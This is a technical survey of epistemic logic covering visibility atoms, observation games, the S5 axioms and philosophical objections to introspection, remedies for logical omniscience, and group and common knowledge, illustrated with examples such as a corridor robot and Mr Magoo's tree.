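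*Possible Worlds Semantics Based on Observation and Communication* (2018) distinguishes three sources of knowledge: observation, communication and inference. The disjunction law is plausible only if observation is the agents' only source. In *Knowledge and action*, Herzig (2015) points out that the 2011 logic can represent the children with muddy foreheads before anyone speaks, but not after they hear that at least one of them is muddy. Herzig therefore evaluates knowledge over a set W of assignments that shrinks with each announcement. The disjunction law then no longer holds, but if p is in O_b, Bob still sees p in every state.

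### Visibility as part of the state

*A poor man's epistemic logic based on propositional assignment and higher-order observation* (Herzig, Lorini and Maffre, 2015) lets visibility vary from state to state. For every variable p and agent a, it adds a visibility atom S_a p, which means "a sees whether p is true". It also adds atoms such as S_a S_b p, "a sees whether b sees p", and so on for chains of any length. Each state gives a truth value to all of these atoms as well as to the ordinary variables. In the medical test example, S_a p is true and S_a S_b p is false, while S_b p is true in some states and false in others.

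The obvious definition of indistinguishability is now that an agent cannot tell s from t when they agree on everything the agent sees in s:

s ∼_a t if and only if s(α) = t(α) for every atom α such that S_a α is true in s.

Cooper and colleagues use two states to show that this relation is not symmetric. In the first state every atom is false, and in the second only p and S_a p are true. In the first state Ann sees nothing, so she cannot rule out the second. But in the second state she sees that p is true, which rules out the first.

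Adding a state in which only p is true shows that the relation is not transitive either. If we write each state as the set of atoms true in it, then {p, S_a p} ∼_a {p}, because the two states agree on p, which is all that Ann sees in the first. Also, {p} ∼_a ∅, because Ann sees nothing in {p}. But {p, S_a p} ∼_a ∅ is false, because Ann sees p in the first state and the two states differ on p.

In both cases, Ann sees p without seeing that she sees it, so she considers it possible that she doesn't see p. To prevent this, Herzig, Lorini and Maffre require states to be introspective. In Cooper and colleagues' version, this means that S_a S_a α must be true for every agent a and atom α, and so must any atom formed by putting more visibility operators in front, such as S_b S_a S_a p.

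If s is introspective and s ∼_a t, then S_a α has the same value in s and t for every α, so Ann sees the same atoms in both. Indistinguishability then means agreement on one set of atoms, as it did with a fixed set O_a, so it is an equivalence relation. The longer atoms ensure that agents in an introspective state consider only introspective states possible. Infinitely many atoms are true in every introspective state, but we can replace these atoms by ⊤ in any formula.

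Knowledge of a variable is now the conjunction of two atoms, since K_a p is equivalent to p ∧ S_a p. Nested knowledge reduces in the same way, from the inside out:

K_a K_b p
↔ K_a (p ∧ S_b p)
↔ K_a p ∧ K_a S_b p
↔ p ∧ S_a p ∧ S_b p ∧ S_a S_b p

In the 2011 logic, Ann automatically knew what Bob could see, so the normal form had only the first three parts. Here, K_a K_b p can be false even when the result is positive and both of them can see it, because S_a S_b p can be false. Adding a third agent's knowledge operator in front of K_a K_b p would double the list to eight atoms.

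Herzig (2019) confirms in *Multiagent epistemic planning* that the visibility law no longer holds, so S_a p no longer implies K_b S_a p. His test case is the gossip problem, in which each of n friends starts with one secret and any two who talk on the phone exchange all the secrets they know. Six friends need eight calls before everyone knows every secret, and twelve before everyone also knows that everyone knows every secret. Under the visibility law the last four calls would be unnecessary, because each friend would know after the eighth call what all the others had learned.

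The disjunction law still holds, and it now applies to visibility atoms too. If q is the result of another test, K_a (S_b p ∨ S_b q) is equivalent to K_a S_b p ∨ K_a S_b q. So Ann cannot know that Bob has access to one of the two results without knowing which. Cooper and colleagues accept the law as part of what seeing means, and mention an extension of the logic in which it fails.

Keeping the atoms independent of each other lets a program reason about them with ordinary propositional logic. Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, note that once we drop atoms that repeat an agent, like S_a S_a p, no combination of truth values for the rest is contradictory. They extend the method to false beliefs by giving each agent two atoms per fact, one for having a true belief about it and one for having a "mere belief", which is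 a belief without knowledge. Someone who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room has a mere belief about where it is, and that belief is true until someone else moves the marble.

### Access as an ordinary variable

One can also keep the sets O_a fixed and describe Bob's access with an ordinary variable. Let g mean that Bob has access to the file, and let r mean that his screen shows a positive result. The constraint is r ↔ (g ∧ p). Bob observes g and r, and Ann observes only p.

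The four admissible states are the combinations of values of p and g. When g is true, r has the same value as p, so Bob knows the result. When g is false, r is false whatever the result is, so he doesn't know it. Kw_b p is therefore equivalent to g. Ann observes p, which leaves both values of g open, so she never knows whether Bob knows the result.

This method can express the kind of partial information that the disjunction law excludes. For two files with access variables g and g′, under the constraint g ∨ g′, Ann can know that Bob can open at least one file even if she doesn't know which. Access can also depend on other facts. If the clinic shows Bob only positive results, we add the constraint g → p, so when Ann reads a negative result, she knows that Bob has no access.

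But this only moves the fixed sets up a level, because it is now common knowledge that Bob knows whether he has access and that Ann does not see g. To let Bob wonder whether someone has told Ann about his access, the model needs another variable, and it needs yet another for Ann's doubts about Bob's doubts. Van der Meyden's representation theorem guarantees that adding enough variables always works for a finite model, whereas visibility atoms provide all the levels from the start.

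| Situation | Fixed sets, no constraint | Visibility atoms, no constraint | Access variables with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann does not know whether Bob sees p | no | yes | yes |
| Ann knows that Bob sees p or sees q, but not which | no | no | yes |
| Doubts about access at any depth, without new variables | no | yes | no |

At the end of their paper, van der Hoek and colleagues sketch a model in which each state specifies the values of the variables and which variables each agent sees. An agent cannot tell two states apart when it sees the same variables with the same values in both. Agents therefore always know what they themselves see, so indistinguishability is an equivalence relation without any special atoms. The modeller can also build in the same dependencies as with g and p by choosing which states to include.

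In physical settings, what an agent sees often follows from other facts. In *What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019), the modeller writes a function that takes the state and returns the variables an agent sees. One of the paper's examples is Big Brother Logic, a system by Gasquet and colleagues for cameras in a two-dimensional plane, where a camera's position, direction and viewing angle determine what it sees. Camera a knows that camera b sees camera c exactly when b sees c and a sees both b and c.

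### Choosing what to reveal

If visibility can change, agents can change it on purpose. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2016), in *Epistemic Boolean Games Based on a Logic of Visibility and Control*, study games in which players set the values of atoms, including visibility atoms. In an example from Herzig's 2015 slides, two agents each have a secret that they can share privately, and both want agent 1 to know agent 2's secret if and only if agent 2 knows agent 1's. Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities in Multi-agent Systems with Private-Data Sharing*, also let agents control the visibility of variables, to study how sharing and hiding data affect what groups of agents can achieve.

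*Boolean Observation Games* (van Ditmarsch and Simon, 2024) describes games in which each player starts with some variables that nobody else can see. The values are fixed, and a player's only move is to choose which of them to reveal and to whom. All players choose at the same time, and their goals are formulas about who knows what.

Two players, Odd and Even, each shake a penny under a cup and look at it privately. Each then decides whether to tell the other how it landed. Even wins if both tell or neither does, and Odd wins if exactly one does. If the players have to decide without regard to their own penny, there is no equilibrium, because the loser could always have won by choosing differently. If each instead reveals heads and hides tails, neither can predict what the other will do, because neither knows the other's penny. Each might therefore win or lose whichever choice they make.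 These strategies are an equilibrium for players who judge a choice by its worst possible outcome, or by its best.

The visibility law also holds in these games. Van Ditmarsch and Simon compare a move to showing someone a card at a table, where the other players can see who is looking at the card but not its face. This keeps the games simple. When the goals concern only who knows whether a variable is true, one can treat each formula Kw_b p as a variable that the owner of p sets by choosing whether to reveal p to b, and no knowledge operators remain. They also describe a version in which players learn only what others reveal to them. In that version, if player 1 whispers to players 2 and 3, player 4 cannot tell whether 2 and 3 have learned anything.

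## The principles of knowledge and the objections to them

The disjunction and visibility laws hold only in special models. Other principles hold in every model whose indistinguishability relations are equivalence relations, and together they make up the logic S5. Several of them are controversial as claims about ordinary knowledge. The two most basic together imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is not true of any person or computer.

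### Five principles and what each one needs

We can state the principles for a single agent, so K needs no subscript here. To show what each principle depends on, we start with an arbitrary relation R, where s R t means that in state s the agent considers t possible.

- Distribution: K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). This holds for any relation. If φ → ψ and φ are both true in every state the agent considers possible, then so is ψ.
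- Knowledge of validities: if φ is valid (true in every state of every model), then so is Kφ. This also holds for any relation, because a formula that is true everywhere is true in the states the agent considers possible.
- Truth: Kφ → φ. This needs R to be reflexive (s R s). The actual state is then one of those the agent considers possible, so whatever is true in all of them is true in it.
- Positive introspection: Kφ → KKφ. This needs R to be transitive. Any state two steps away from s is then also one step away, so if φ is true in every state one step away, it is true in every state two steps away.
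- Negative introspection: ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ. This needs R to be Euclidean, which means that if s R t and s R u, then t R u. Suppose that in s the agent considers possible a state u where φ is false. In every other state t it considers possible, it would consider u possible too, so ¬Kφ is true in all of them.

For the last three, the property is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose transitivity fails, so that s R t and t R u but not s R u. Let p be false at u and true everywhere else. Then Kp is true at s but false at t, so KKp is false at s and positive introspection fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many such correspondences between principles and properties. With them, people can argue about a principle by arguing about the relation, and vice versa.

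A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, so positive introspection follows from truth and negative introspection. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (2025) derives it directly:

1. Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ, by truth, since K¬Kφ would imply ¬Kφ.
2. ¬K¬Kφ → K¬K¬Kφ, by negative introspection applied to ¬Kφ.
3. ¬K¬Kφ → Kφ, by negative introspection read backwards.
4. K¬K¬Kφ → KKφ, because the agent knows the validity in line 3 and can distribute K over it.

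Lines 1, 2 and 4 together imply positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ. Anyone who accepts the truth principle but rejects positive introspection must therefore reject negative introspection.

As a proof system, S5 consists of propositional logic, the formulas above as axioms, and two rules. By the first rule, we can infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. By the second, we can infer Kφ from φ, but only if we have already proved φ, so we cannot infer that the agent knows p merely because p is true.

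S5 is sound, meaning that every formula it proves is valid in all models with equivalence relations, and complete, meaning that it proves every formula valid in all those models. Soundness follows from the one-line arguments above. To prove completeness, one takes a formula that S5 cannot refute and builds a model with a state where it is true. The model's states are maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning consistent sets that become inconsistent if one adds any other formula. The agent considers t possible in s when t contains every φ for which s contains Kφ. The axioms make this relation an equivalence relation, and each formula is true at exactly the states that contain it.

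Models with observable variables satisfy no general principles beyond those of S5, provided the modeller is free to choose the constraint. Any formula that S5 does not prove is false somewhere in a finite model, and by van der Meyden's representation theorem, some choice of variables and constraint reproduces that model.

### Belief

Beliefs can be false, so the logic of belief has to drop the truth principle. The usual replacement is ¬B⊥, where B means "the agent believes that" and ⊥ is a contradiction. This principle requires beliefs to be consistent, and it holds when, in every state, the agent considers at least one state possible. Together with distribution, belief in all validities and the two introspection principles for B, it gives the logic KD45.

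Suppose, for example, that the robot in the corridor trusts its camera completely, but the camera can miss an obstacle. When the camera detects no obstacle, the robot considers only state 00 possible, where the way is clear. In state 10, where the camera has missed an obstacle, the robot therefore believes ¬o, which is false. The relation is still transitive and Euclidean, so the robot believes that it believes the way is clear. KD45 also makes B(Bφ → φ) valid, so an agent believes that its beliefs are true even when they are false.

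Combining the logics of knowledge and belief causes a problem. In 1993 Voorbraak showed that if knowledge obeys S5, beliefs are consistent, and an agent believes whatever it knows, then BKφ → Kφ follows. This means that an agent that believes it knows something does know it. Suppose, to the contrary, that the agent believes it knows φ but does not know φ. By negative introspection it knows that it does not know φ, so it believes this too. It then believes both Kφ and ¬Kφ, which contradicts the assumption that its beliefs are consistent.

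One more plausible assumption, that an agent that believes φ also believes that it knows φ, makes knowledge and belief the same thing. Bφ then implies BKφ, which implies Kφ. Kraus and Lehmann pointed this out in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van der Hoek later showed that giving up any one of the four assumptions (negative introspection for knowledge, consistency of belief, and the two principles linking knowledge and belief) prevents this collapse. Negative introspection is the natural one to give up because it is the least plausible.

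### Against negative introspection

In the earlier marble example, suppose someone has moved the marble and the woman who put it in the basket still believes it is there. She does not know that it is there, because it isn't. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, and if asked, she would say she knew where the marble was. Language models that guess when they lack the answer may be similar.

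An S5 model cannot describe her in this way. For ¬Kp to be true, the model must include a state she considers possible in which the marble is not in the basket. But then she also knows that she considers this possible, so she is in doubt rather than firmly holding a false belief.

Unawareness poses a difficulty, as false beliefs do. A person who has never heard of a theorem does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.

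Hintikka rejected negative introspection for a different reason. For him, a state is an alternative for an agent if it is compatible with everything the agent now knows, and this includes states in which the agent has learned more. From those states, the earlier state is not an alternative, because the agent knows less there, so the relation is not symmetric. Without negative introspection, the remaining four principles make up the logic S4, which is probably the closest to Hintikka's own view. Other philosophers have proposed logics of knowledge between S4 and S5.

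Computer scientists and game theorists keep the principle because it suits the agents they study. Adopting it means assuming that the agent has a complete overview of the possible states and of its own information. This is reasonable for an idealised player who has thought through a game, but not for the woman with the marble.

### Against positive introspection

Hintikka accepted positive introspection, though not because he thought that people can observe their own minds reliably. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his argument, which concerns a strong concept of knowledge. In this sense, you know something only if your evidence is so good that no further inquiry could give you a reason to stop believing it. If your evidence left open the possibility that you did not know, further inquiry might reveal that you did not, which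 would be a reason to stop believing. So evidence that is conclusive in this sense must also establish that you know.

This does not carry over to weaker concepts of knowledge. Reliabilists, for instance, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. On this account, someone with good eyesight who has no idea how reliable it is still knows what they see, but may have no way of knowing that they know it.

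The philosopher Timothy Williamson has an objection that is meant to cover every agent whose observations are inexact, however well the agent reasons. Dutant, in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, lays it out as follows. Mr Magoo is looking at a tree and judging its height by eye, with a possible error of one inch either way. Let pᵢ mean that the tree is i inches tall. The argument has six premises:

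1. p₁₀₀: the tree is in fact 100 inches tall.
2. K¬p₀: Magoo knows that it is not 0 inches tall.
3. K(K¬pᵢ → ¬pᵢ₊₁), for every i: Magoo knows his margin for error.
4. Distribution.
5. Truth.
6. Positive introspection.

According to Premise 3, Magoo knows that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. This conditional is true because his eyesight is not good enough to tell the two heights apart. If the tree were i + 1 inches tall, he could judge correctly that it was not i inches tall only by luck, so he would not know it.

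From K¬p₀, positive introspection gives KK¬p₀. Magoo also knows that if K¬p₀, then ¬p₁, so distribution gives K¬p₁. Repeating these steps gives K¬p₂ and, after 100 rounds in all, K¬p₁₀₀. By the truth principle, the tree is not 100 inches tall, which contradicts premise 1.

Williamson gives up positive introspection and presents a model in which all the other premises are true. Its states are the possible heights of the tree, and Magoo cannot tell two heights apart when they differ by at most one inch. Indistinguishability is therefore reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. When the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo considers 99, 100 and 101 possible, so he knows that it is not 98. He does not know that he knows this, because he considers 99 possible, and at 99 he would consider 98 possible. Each further level of knowledge requires the actual height to be another inch away from the height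 he rules out. At 100 inches, Magoo has 99 levels of knowledge that the tree is not 0 inches tall, but lacks the hundredth.

Dutant thinks this result is hard to accept because it implies that no possible agent, however idealised, could have unlimited levels of knowledge about anything it observes inexactly. Even Magoo's knowledge that the tree is not a thousandth of an inch tall would have a limited number of levels.

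Williamson also has a more general argument, which does not require Magoo to know his own margin for error. Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, illustrates it using a clock with one hand and no marks. It is 4 o'clock, and Magoo can see well enough to know that it is not 6. The argument applies the margin for error to his knowledge of his own knowledge. If he knows that he knows something, he must still know it in any situation too similar for him to notice the difference. By positive introspection, Magoo knows at 4:00 that he knows it is not 6, so he would also know at 4:01 that it is not 6. After 120 such steps, he knows at 6:00 that it is not 6.

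### Replies to the margin-for-error argument

Premise 3 makes what Magoo knows depend on the height of the tree. In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2004) makes an agent's knowledge depend on its perception instead, and the argument no longer works. Halpern's example is a robot that tastes coffee with a sweetness sensor. The sensor measures sugar in steps of ten grains and can be off by up to four grains, so n grains can produce any reading from (n − 4)/10 to (n + 4)/10, with both numbers rounded down. With 16 grains in the cup, the reading can be 1 or 2.

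A reading of 1 is compatible with 6 to 23 grains, and a reading of 2 with 16 to 33. Suppose there are 16 grains and the sensor reads 2. A robot that knows how its sensor works then knows there are not 15 grains. The margin-for-error principle rules this out, because 15 and 16 differ by only one grain. The principle fails because the sensor cannot read 2 when there are 15 grains, even though the robot often cannot tell 15 from 16.

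A state in this model is a pair, the amount of sugar and the reading, and the robot cannot tell two states apart when they have the same reading. The reading is an observable variable, so indistinguishability is an equivalence relation and positive introspection holds. Halpern can still explain why indistinguishability seems intransitive, because the robot's reports can be intransitive even though the relation is transitive. If the robot reports that two cups are equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most one, it will report that a cup reading 0 matches a cup reading 1, and that a cup reading 1 matches a cup reading 2, but not that the first matches the last.

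Dutant applies the same idea to the tree. On the revised principle, if Magoo *estimates* that the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it is not i. The principle still prevents him from ever knowing the exact height. But Magoo may now know that a 100-inch tree is not 101 inches tall, if his estimate is 99, and the chain of inferences cannot start.

Halpern's model assumes that the agent has perfect access to its own reading, but Dutant does not think this is always true. Suppose Magoo estimates the tree at 100 inches, so he knows it is not 98, but he can be off by one inch about what his estimate is. As far as he can tell, his estimate might have been 99, and an estimate of 99 would have left a height of 98 open. He therefore rules out 98, and knows that it is wrong, but does not know that he knows this. On this view, inexact observation of the world is compatible with positive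 introspection, which fails only when the agent observes itself inexactly.

Other replies keep the tree's height as the measure but restrict what Magoo can do with his margin. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues that a margin for error applies only to what an agent knows as a result of looking. Magoo can therefore use his knowledge of the margin at most once after each look at the tree, whereas Williamson's argument requires him to use it 100 times. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, points out that the case for margins depends on the assumption that the measured quantity could easily have been different. If the tree could not easily have had another height, there is no nearby situation in which Magoo's judgement would have been wrong.

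Some philosophers also deny the principle behind the margins, that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. In an example by Neta and Rohrbaugh, someone drinks a glass of pure water next to a person who has just won the lottery. If that person had lost, as almost happened, they would have poisoned the water. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, although this belief could easily have been false. Williamson replies that the argument against positive introspection needs margins only in cases like the tree, not the general principle.

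Tarnowski accepts the argument about the tree but rejects the one about the clock. Bad eyesight explains why knowledge about trees and clocks has a margin for error, but not why knowledge of one's own mind should have one. If margins apply only to statements without K or B in them, positive introspection still fails because of premise 3, but an agent that believes p can always know that it believes p. Tarnowski supports this with the idea that people find out what they believe by thinking about the matter itself rather than observing themselves. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, use the same idea to defend a version of positive introspection, so they disagree with Tarnowski about how much it supports.

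Another objection to positive introspection does not depend on margins. In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine a man called Dudley who says that he knows he has hands but does not have 100 levels of knowledge of it. Dudley says only what he believes, and never believes what he knows to be false, so he does not know that he has 100 levels of knowledge. If positive introspection were true, anyone who knew that they had hands would have 100 levels of knowledge and would know that they did. It would follow that Dudley does not know he has hands, merely because he made a modest remark about the hundredth level.

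Halpern's robot shows that an agent with inexact sensors can satisfy S5, but not that people do. Dudley's case concerns what people sincerely say and believe about their own knowledge, which a model where K depends only on a sensor reading does not describe.

### Knowledge as the designer's ascription

Computer scientists usually answer these objections with the external account of knowledge from Fagin, Halpern and Vardi. In this account, the designer of a system ascribes knowledge to its agents, and K_a φ means only that a's local state guarantees φ, given how the system works.

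On this reading, both introspection principles hold trivially. Whether a's local state guarantees φ depends only on that state, so the answer is the same in all states that a cannot tell apart, and a does not have to introspect. The woman with the marble is no longer a problem either. What she has seen is compatible with someone having moved the marble, so her information does not determine where it is, whether or not she is in doubt.

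Under this defence, K-formulas cannot distinguish a reckless robot from a careful one with the same information. For example, two robots might have the same unreliable camera, but when it detects no obstacle, one drives on while the other stops to check. Neither knows that the way is clear, and exactly the same K-formulas are true of both. They differ in what they believe or do, and the designer needs a belief operator or a description of their programs to express that difference.

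This reading also allows very simple things to count as knowers. In the original corridor, where the camera never misses an obstacle, the cable between camera and robot carries the value of c. If we count the cable as an agent, it knows that the way is clear whenever the robot does. So "the robot knows that the way is clear" means that the robot's input guarantees this, whether or not its program ever draws the conclusion.

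Dutant's problem about imperfect access to one's own estimates becomes a question of where to draw an agent's boundaries. Suppose a sensor sends its reading to a planning program over a noisy line. If the two are separate agents, the planner may not know what the sensor knows, but it always knows what it knows. If they are one agent whose local state includes both the reading and the noisy copy, introspection holds for the whole agent, although there may be no part of the program that can use it.

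### Logical omniscience

The gap between what an agent's information guarantees and what the agent can work out comes from the first two principles. Suppose that ψ follows logically from φ. Then:

1. φ → ψ is valid.
2. K(φ → ψ) is valid, by knowledge of validities.
3. Kφ → Kψ is valid, by distribution.

An agent that knows φ therefore knows everything that follows from it, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of premises. The agent also knows every logical truth, since these follow from no premises. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It does not depend on introspection or equivalence relations, so moving from S5 to S4 or KD45 does not remove it.

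Consider an eavesdropper whose only observable variable is a number N, under the constraint that P and Q are primes with P ≤ Q and P × Q = N. If N is 8,633, the only admissible state has P = 89 and Q = 97, so the eavesdropper knows both factors. The same is true if N has 600 digits, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. S5 therefore implies that every eavesdropper knows the secret key in the RSA encryption system, even though RSA publishes numbers like this and relies on eavesdroppers being unable to factor them.

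Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, identify three fields in which omniscience matters in practice: security, distributed computing and game theory. In distributed computing, acting optimally can require knowledge that a processor could not compute in a reasonable time. In game theory, players may be unable to calculate an equilibrium, in which case a theory that assumes they know it will predict their behaviour badly.

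Hintikka recognised in 1962 that someone who knows p may fail to see that q follows from it. At first he proposed a change of terminology. If a person knows some axioms but denies a distant consequence of them, he called the denial "indefensible" rather than the person irrational, because someone could talk them out of it by going through the proof. Critics objected that this word places the fault in the statement, when the problem is the person's limited ability to reason.

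*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats omniscience as a family of closure principles. These include knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, knowing φ whenever one knows a logically equivalent formula, and similar principles for "and" and "or". Separating the principles is helpful because one may want to keep only some of them. It seems fair to expect an agent that knows φ ∧ ψ to know φ, but not to expect it to know the factors of a 600-digit number just because they follow from what it knows.

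### Awareness

The most direct remedy is to say which formulas the agent can have in mind. An awareness model gives each state s a set A(s) of formulas that the agent is aware of there. The agent explicitly knows φ at s if two conditions hold:

- φ is true in every state that the agent considers possible, and
- φ is in A(s).

The first condition alone, which is the ordinary definition of K, now gives only implicit knowledge. We describe the eavesdropper by leaving the formula P = 89 out of A(s), so the eavesdropper knows the factors implicitly but not explicitly.

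A(s) is difficult to choose. The definition allows an agent to be aware of φ ∧ ψ but not of ψ ∧ φ, or of a conjunction but of neither of its parts. Added conditions can exclude such cases, but they bring some omniscience back. For example, suppose that an agent is aware of all the parts of any formula it is aware of. If it explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ, then it is aware of ψ and so explicitly knows ψ, which makes distribution valid again.

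Another natural assumption is that an agent is aware of every formula made up of concepts it has. This suits someone who has never heard of prime numbers, but it does not solve the factoring problem. An eavesdropper who understands what N, P and Q mean would be aware of P = 89, and so would again know it explicitly. To solve the problem, A(s) would have to depend on what the eavesdropper can compute.

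### Impossible worlds

Another approach still defines knowledge as truth in every state the agent considers possible, but allows some of those states to be logically impossible. An eavesdropper who cannot factor 8,633 may consider possible a state in which P is 83, even though 83 does not divide 8,633, and so does not know that P is 89.

At an ordinary state, the truth of a complex formula depends on the truth of its parts. Applying this rule at an impossible state would make the laws of logic hold there too, so the modeller instead lists the formulas that are true there. The list may contain φ ∧ ψ but not φ, or both φ and ¬φ. The laws of logic still hold at all ordinary states, including the actual one. But as with awareness sets, the modeller has to supply the list, and it does not explain why the agent makes one mistake and not another.

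Impossible worlds have an advantage over awareness sets when the agent has degrees of confidence. In Halpern and Pucella's example, an agent gives a probability of 1/3 to a number n being prime. If n is prime, it is prime in every ordinary world, so the probability that it is prime must be 1. Adding an awareness set does not change this, because the set affects only what the agent knows. But if the agent gives some probability to impossible worlds in which n is not prime, the probability that n is prime can be 1/3.

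Allowing impossible states also invalidates the usual laws of probability. If an impossible state with probability 0.2 contains both φ and ¬φ, and the remaining states are ordinary, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add up to 1.2. Halpern and Pucella show that the only general law left about the size of a probability is that it lies between 0 and 1.

### Algorithmic knowledge

The third approach gives the agent an algorithm that takes a formula and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ if the algorithm returns "Yes". The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the agent knows φ in the ordinary sense, and "No" only when the agent does not.

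The eavesdropper's algorithm might divide N by each prime in turn and give up after a million attempts. It finds the factor 89 of 8,633 on the 24th attempt, but returns "?" for a product of two 300-digit primes. The computation accounts for this difference, so the modeller does not have to list which formulas the eavesdropper knows.

Security researchers use algorithms of this kind to describe what an attacker can do. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* gives one for the Dolev–Yao attacker, a standard model in protocol analysis. This attacker can intercept messages, take them apart and resend them, but can decrypt them only with keys it has. To decide whether the attacker has a certain message, the algorithm checks whether the attacker can extract it from intercepted messages using those keys.

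Results about such an attacker hold only for the algorithm it uses. A protocol that keeps a secret from a Dolev–Yao attacker may not keep it from one that can factor large numbers. There are also few general principles to rely on. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* studies agents that draw conclusions from their observations using a fixed set of deduction rules, and those rules determine which principles hold for the agents' explicit knowledge.

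Ordinary knowledge is still useful alongside algorithmic knowledge. For example, a designer may want Alice to know that an attacker cannot compute a secret. Alice's knowledge can be implicit, since it is what her information guarantees, but the attacker's must be explicit. If the attacker's knowledge were implicit too, the attacker would count as knowing every secret that its messages determine, no matter how good the encryption is.

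### What remains of the five principles

Awareness, impossible worlds and algorithms all weaken the logic far more than the factoring example requires. Halpern and Pucella present a theorem that, for any finite list of formulas and any consistent description of the facts, each approach has a model in which the description is true and the agent knows exactly the formulas on the list. Since the list can be empty, can contain φ ∧ ψ without φ, or can contain a falsehood, none of the five principles remains valid, and only propositional logic is left.

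With awareness, the proof uses an agent that considers no states possible. Every formula is then trivially true in all the states it considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows. Requiring the actual state to be among those the agent considers possible, as in S5, restores the truth principle for both awareness and impossible worlds. In the third approach, a sound algorithm restores it. Distribution, knowledge of validities and the two kinds of introspection remain invalid unless the modeller adds conditions to restore them. The remedies therefore make it possible to describe a limited reasoner, but the modeller must still specify most of its limits.

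In recent work, logicians have tried to make agents' limits part of the logic. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that getting information takes time, memory or energy. Its models assign to each piece of evidence the budgets sufficient to observe it. The budgets come from a semiring, a set of quantities with operations that behave like addition and multiplication, so the same logic can handle different kinds of resources. Each knowledge operator carries a budget, so the logic can distinguish what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. Unlike the bare awareness and impossible-worlds models, these logics have complete sets of axioms about knowledge and resources.

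This system assigns costs only to observation, so it suits a robot that has to decide whether a second sensor reading is worth the battery power. It does not capture the limits of the eavesdropper, which has already observed N but lacks the resources for the computation.

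## Group knowledge and public announcements

At 00 in the corridor, the robot and the operator both know that the way is clear, but the operator does not know that the robot knows. It is therefore unclear whether they "know it as a group". Halpern and Moses define several kinds of group knowledge, and the kind a group needs depends on its task.

### Everyone knows, distributed knowledge and common knowledge

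Let G be a group of agents.

- Everyone in G knows φ, written E φ, when K_a φ is true for every agent a in G.
- G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D φ, when someone who had all the members' information together would know φ.
- G has common knowledge of φ, written C φ, when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E²φ is short for E E φ, and so on, C φ means that E^k φ is true for every k from 1 upwards.

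The truth clauses for E φ and D φ resemble the one for K_a φ, but use different relations between states. E φ is true at s when φ is true in every state that at least one member cannot tell apart from s, so its relation is the union of the members' relations. D φ is true at s when φ is true in every state that *no* member can tell apart from s, so its relation is the intersection of the members' relations. This leaves fewer states to check, so the group knows more.

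E²φ is true at s when φ is true in every state that we can reach from s in two links, which may belong to different agents. φ is common knowledge at s, written Cφ, when φ is true in every state that we can reach from s by a chain of such links of any length.

The intersection of equivalence relations is an equivalence relation, and so is the relation that links worlds connected by a chain of them, so D and C obey all the principles of S5. A union of equivalence relations need not be transitive, so E can lack positive introspection, meaning that everyone may know something without everyone knowing that everyone knows it.

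Common knowledge of φ implies E^k φ for every k, E φ implies D φ, and D φ implies φ. Halpern and Moses point out that these kinds of group knowledge are equivalent when all processors read the same shared memory and know only what is in it. The differences matter in a network, where each processor has its own memory.

### The corridor again

In the corridor, the operator cannot tell 00 from 01, and the robot cannot tell 01 from 11.

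| Formula | Reading | 00 | 01 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E ¬o | both know that the way is clear | true | false | false |
| E²¬o | both know that both know it | false | false | false |
| C ¬o | it is common knowledge that the way is clear | false | false | false |
| D ¬o | together they know that the way is clear | true | true | false |
| D (¬o ∧ c) | together they know that there is a false alarm | false | true | false |
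| C (o → c) | it is common knowledge that the camera misses nothing | true | true | true |

At 00, it is not common knowledge that the way is clear, because a chain leads from 00 through 01 to 11, where there is an obstacle. The chain connects all three admissible states, so at any of them the two agents have common knowledge only of what holds in all three.

Pooling their information, by contrast, always lets the agents identify the exact state, because no two states look the same to both of them. At 01, the robot knows that the camera is reporting an obstacle and the operator knows that there isn't one. They need both facts to know that the alarm is false.

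### Pooling variables and sharing variables

When observable variables define the agents' relations, two states are indistinguishable to every member of G if they agree on every variable that any member observes. Pooling the members' knowledge therefore means taking the union of their sets O_a. The robot and the operator together know what a single agent with the set O_r ∪ O_h = {o, c} would know. E φ holds if φ is true in every admissible state that agrees with the current one on all of O_a for at least one member a.

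If every assignment is admissible, common knowledge is what a group knows from the variables that *all* its members see. Suppose two states agree on all the shared variables. We can get from one to the other by changing the remaining variables one at a time. Each change is invisible to some member, so a chain connects the two states.

A constraint can break the chain. Suppose the camera never errs, so that the constraint is o ↔ c and only the states 00 and 11 are admissible. The robot still sees only c and the operator only o, but each can tell the two states apart, so no chain connects them. When there is an obstacle, this is common knowledge, even though the two agents share no variable. Su and colleagues prove more generally that if each member of a group can express a formula, given the constraint, in variables that it observes, then the formula is common knowledge in the group whenever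 it is true. Here the robot can express "there is an obstacle" as c and the operator can express it as o.

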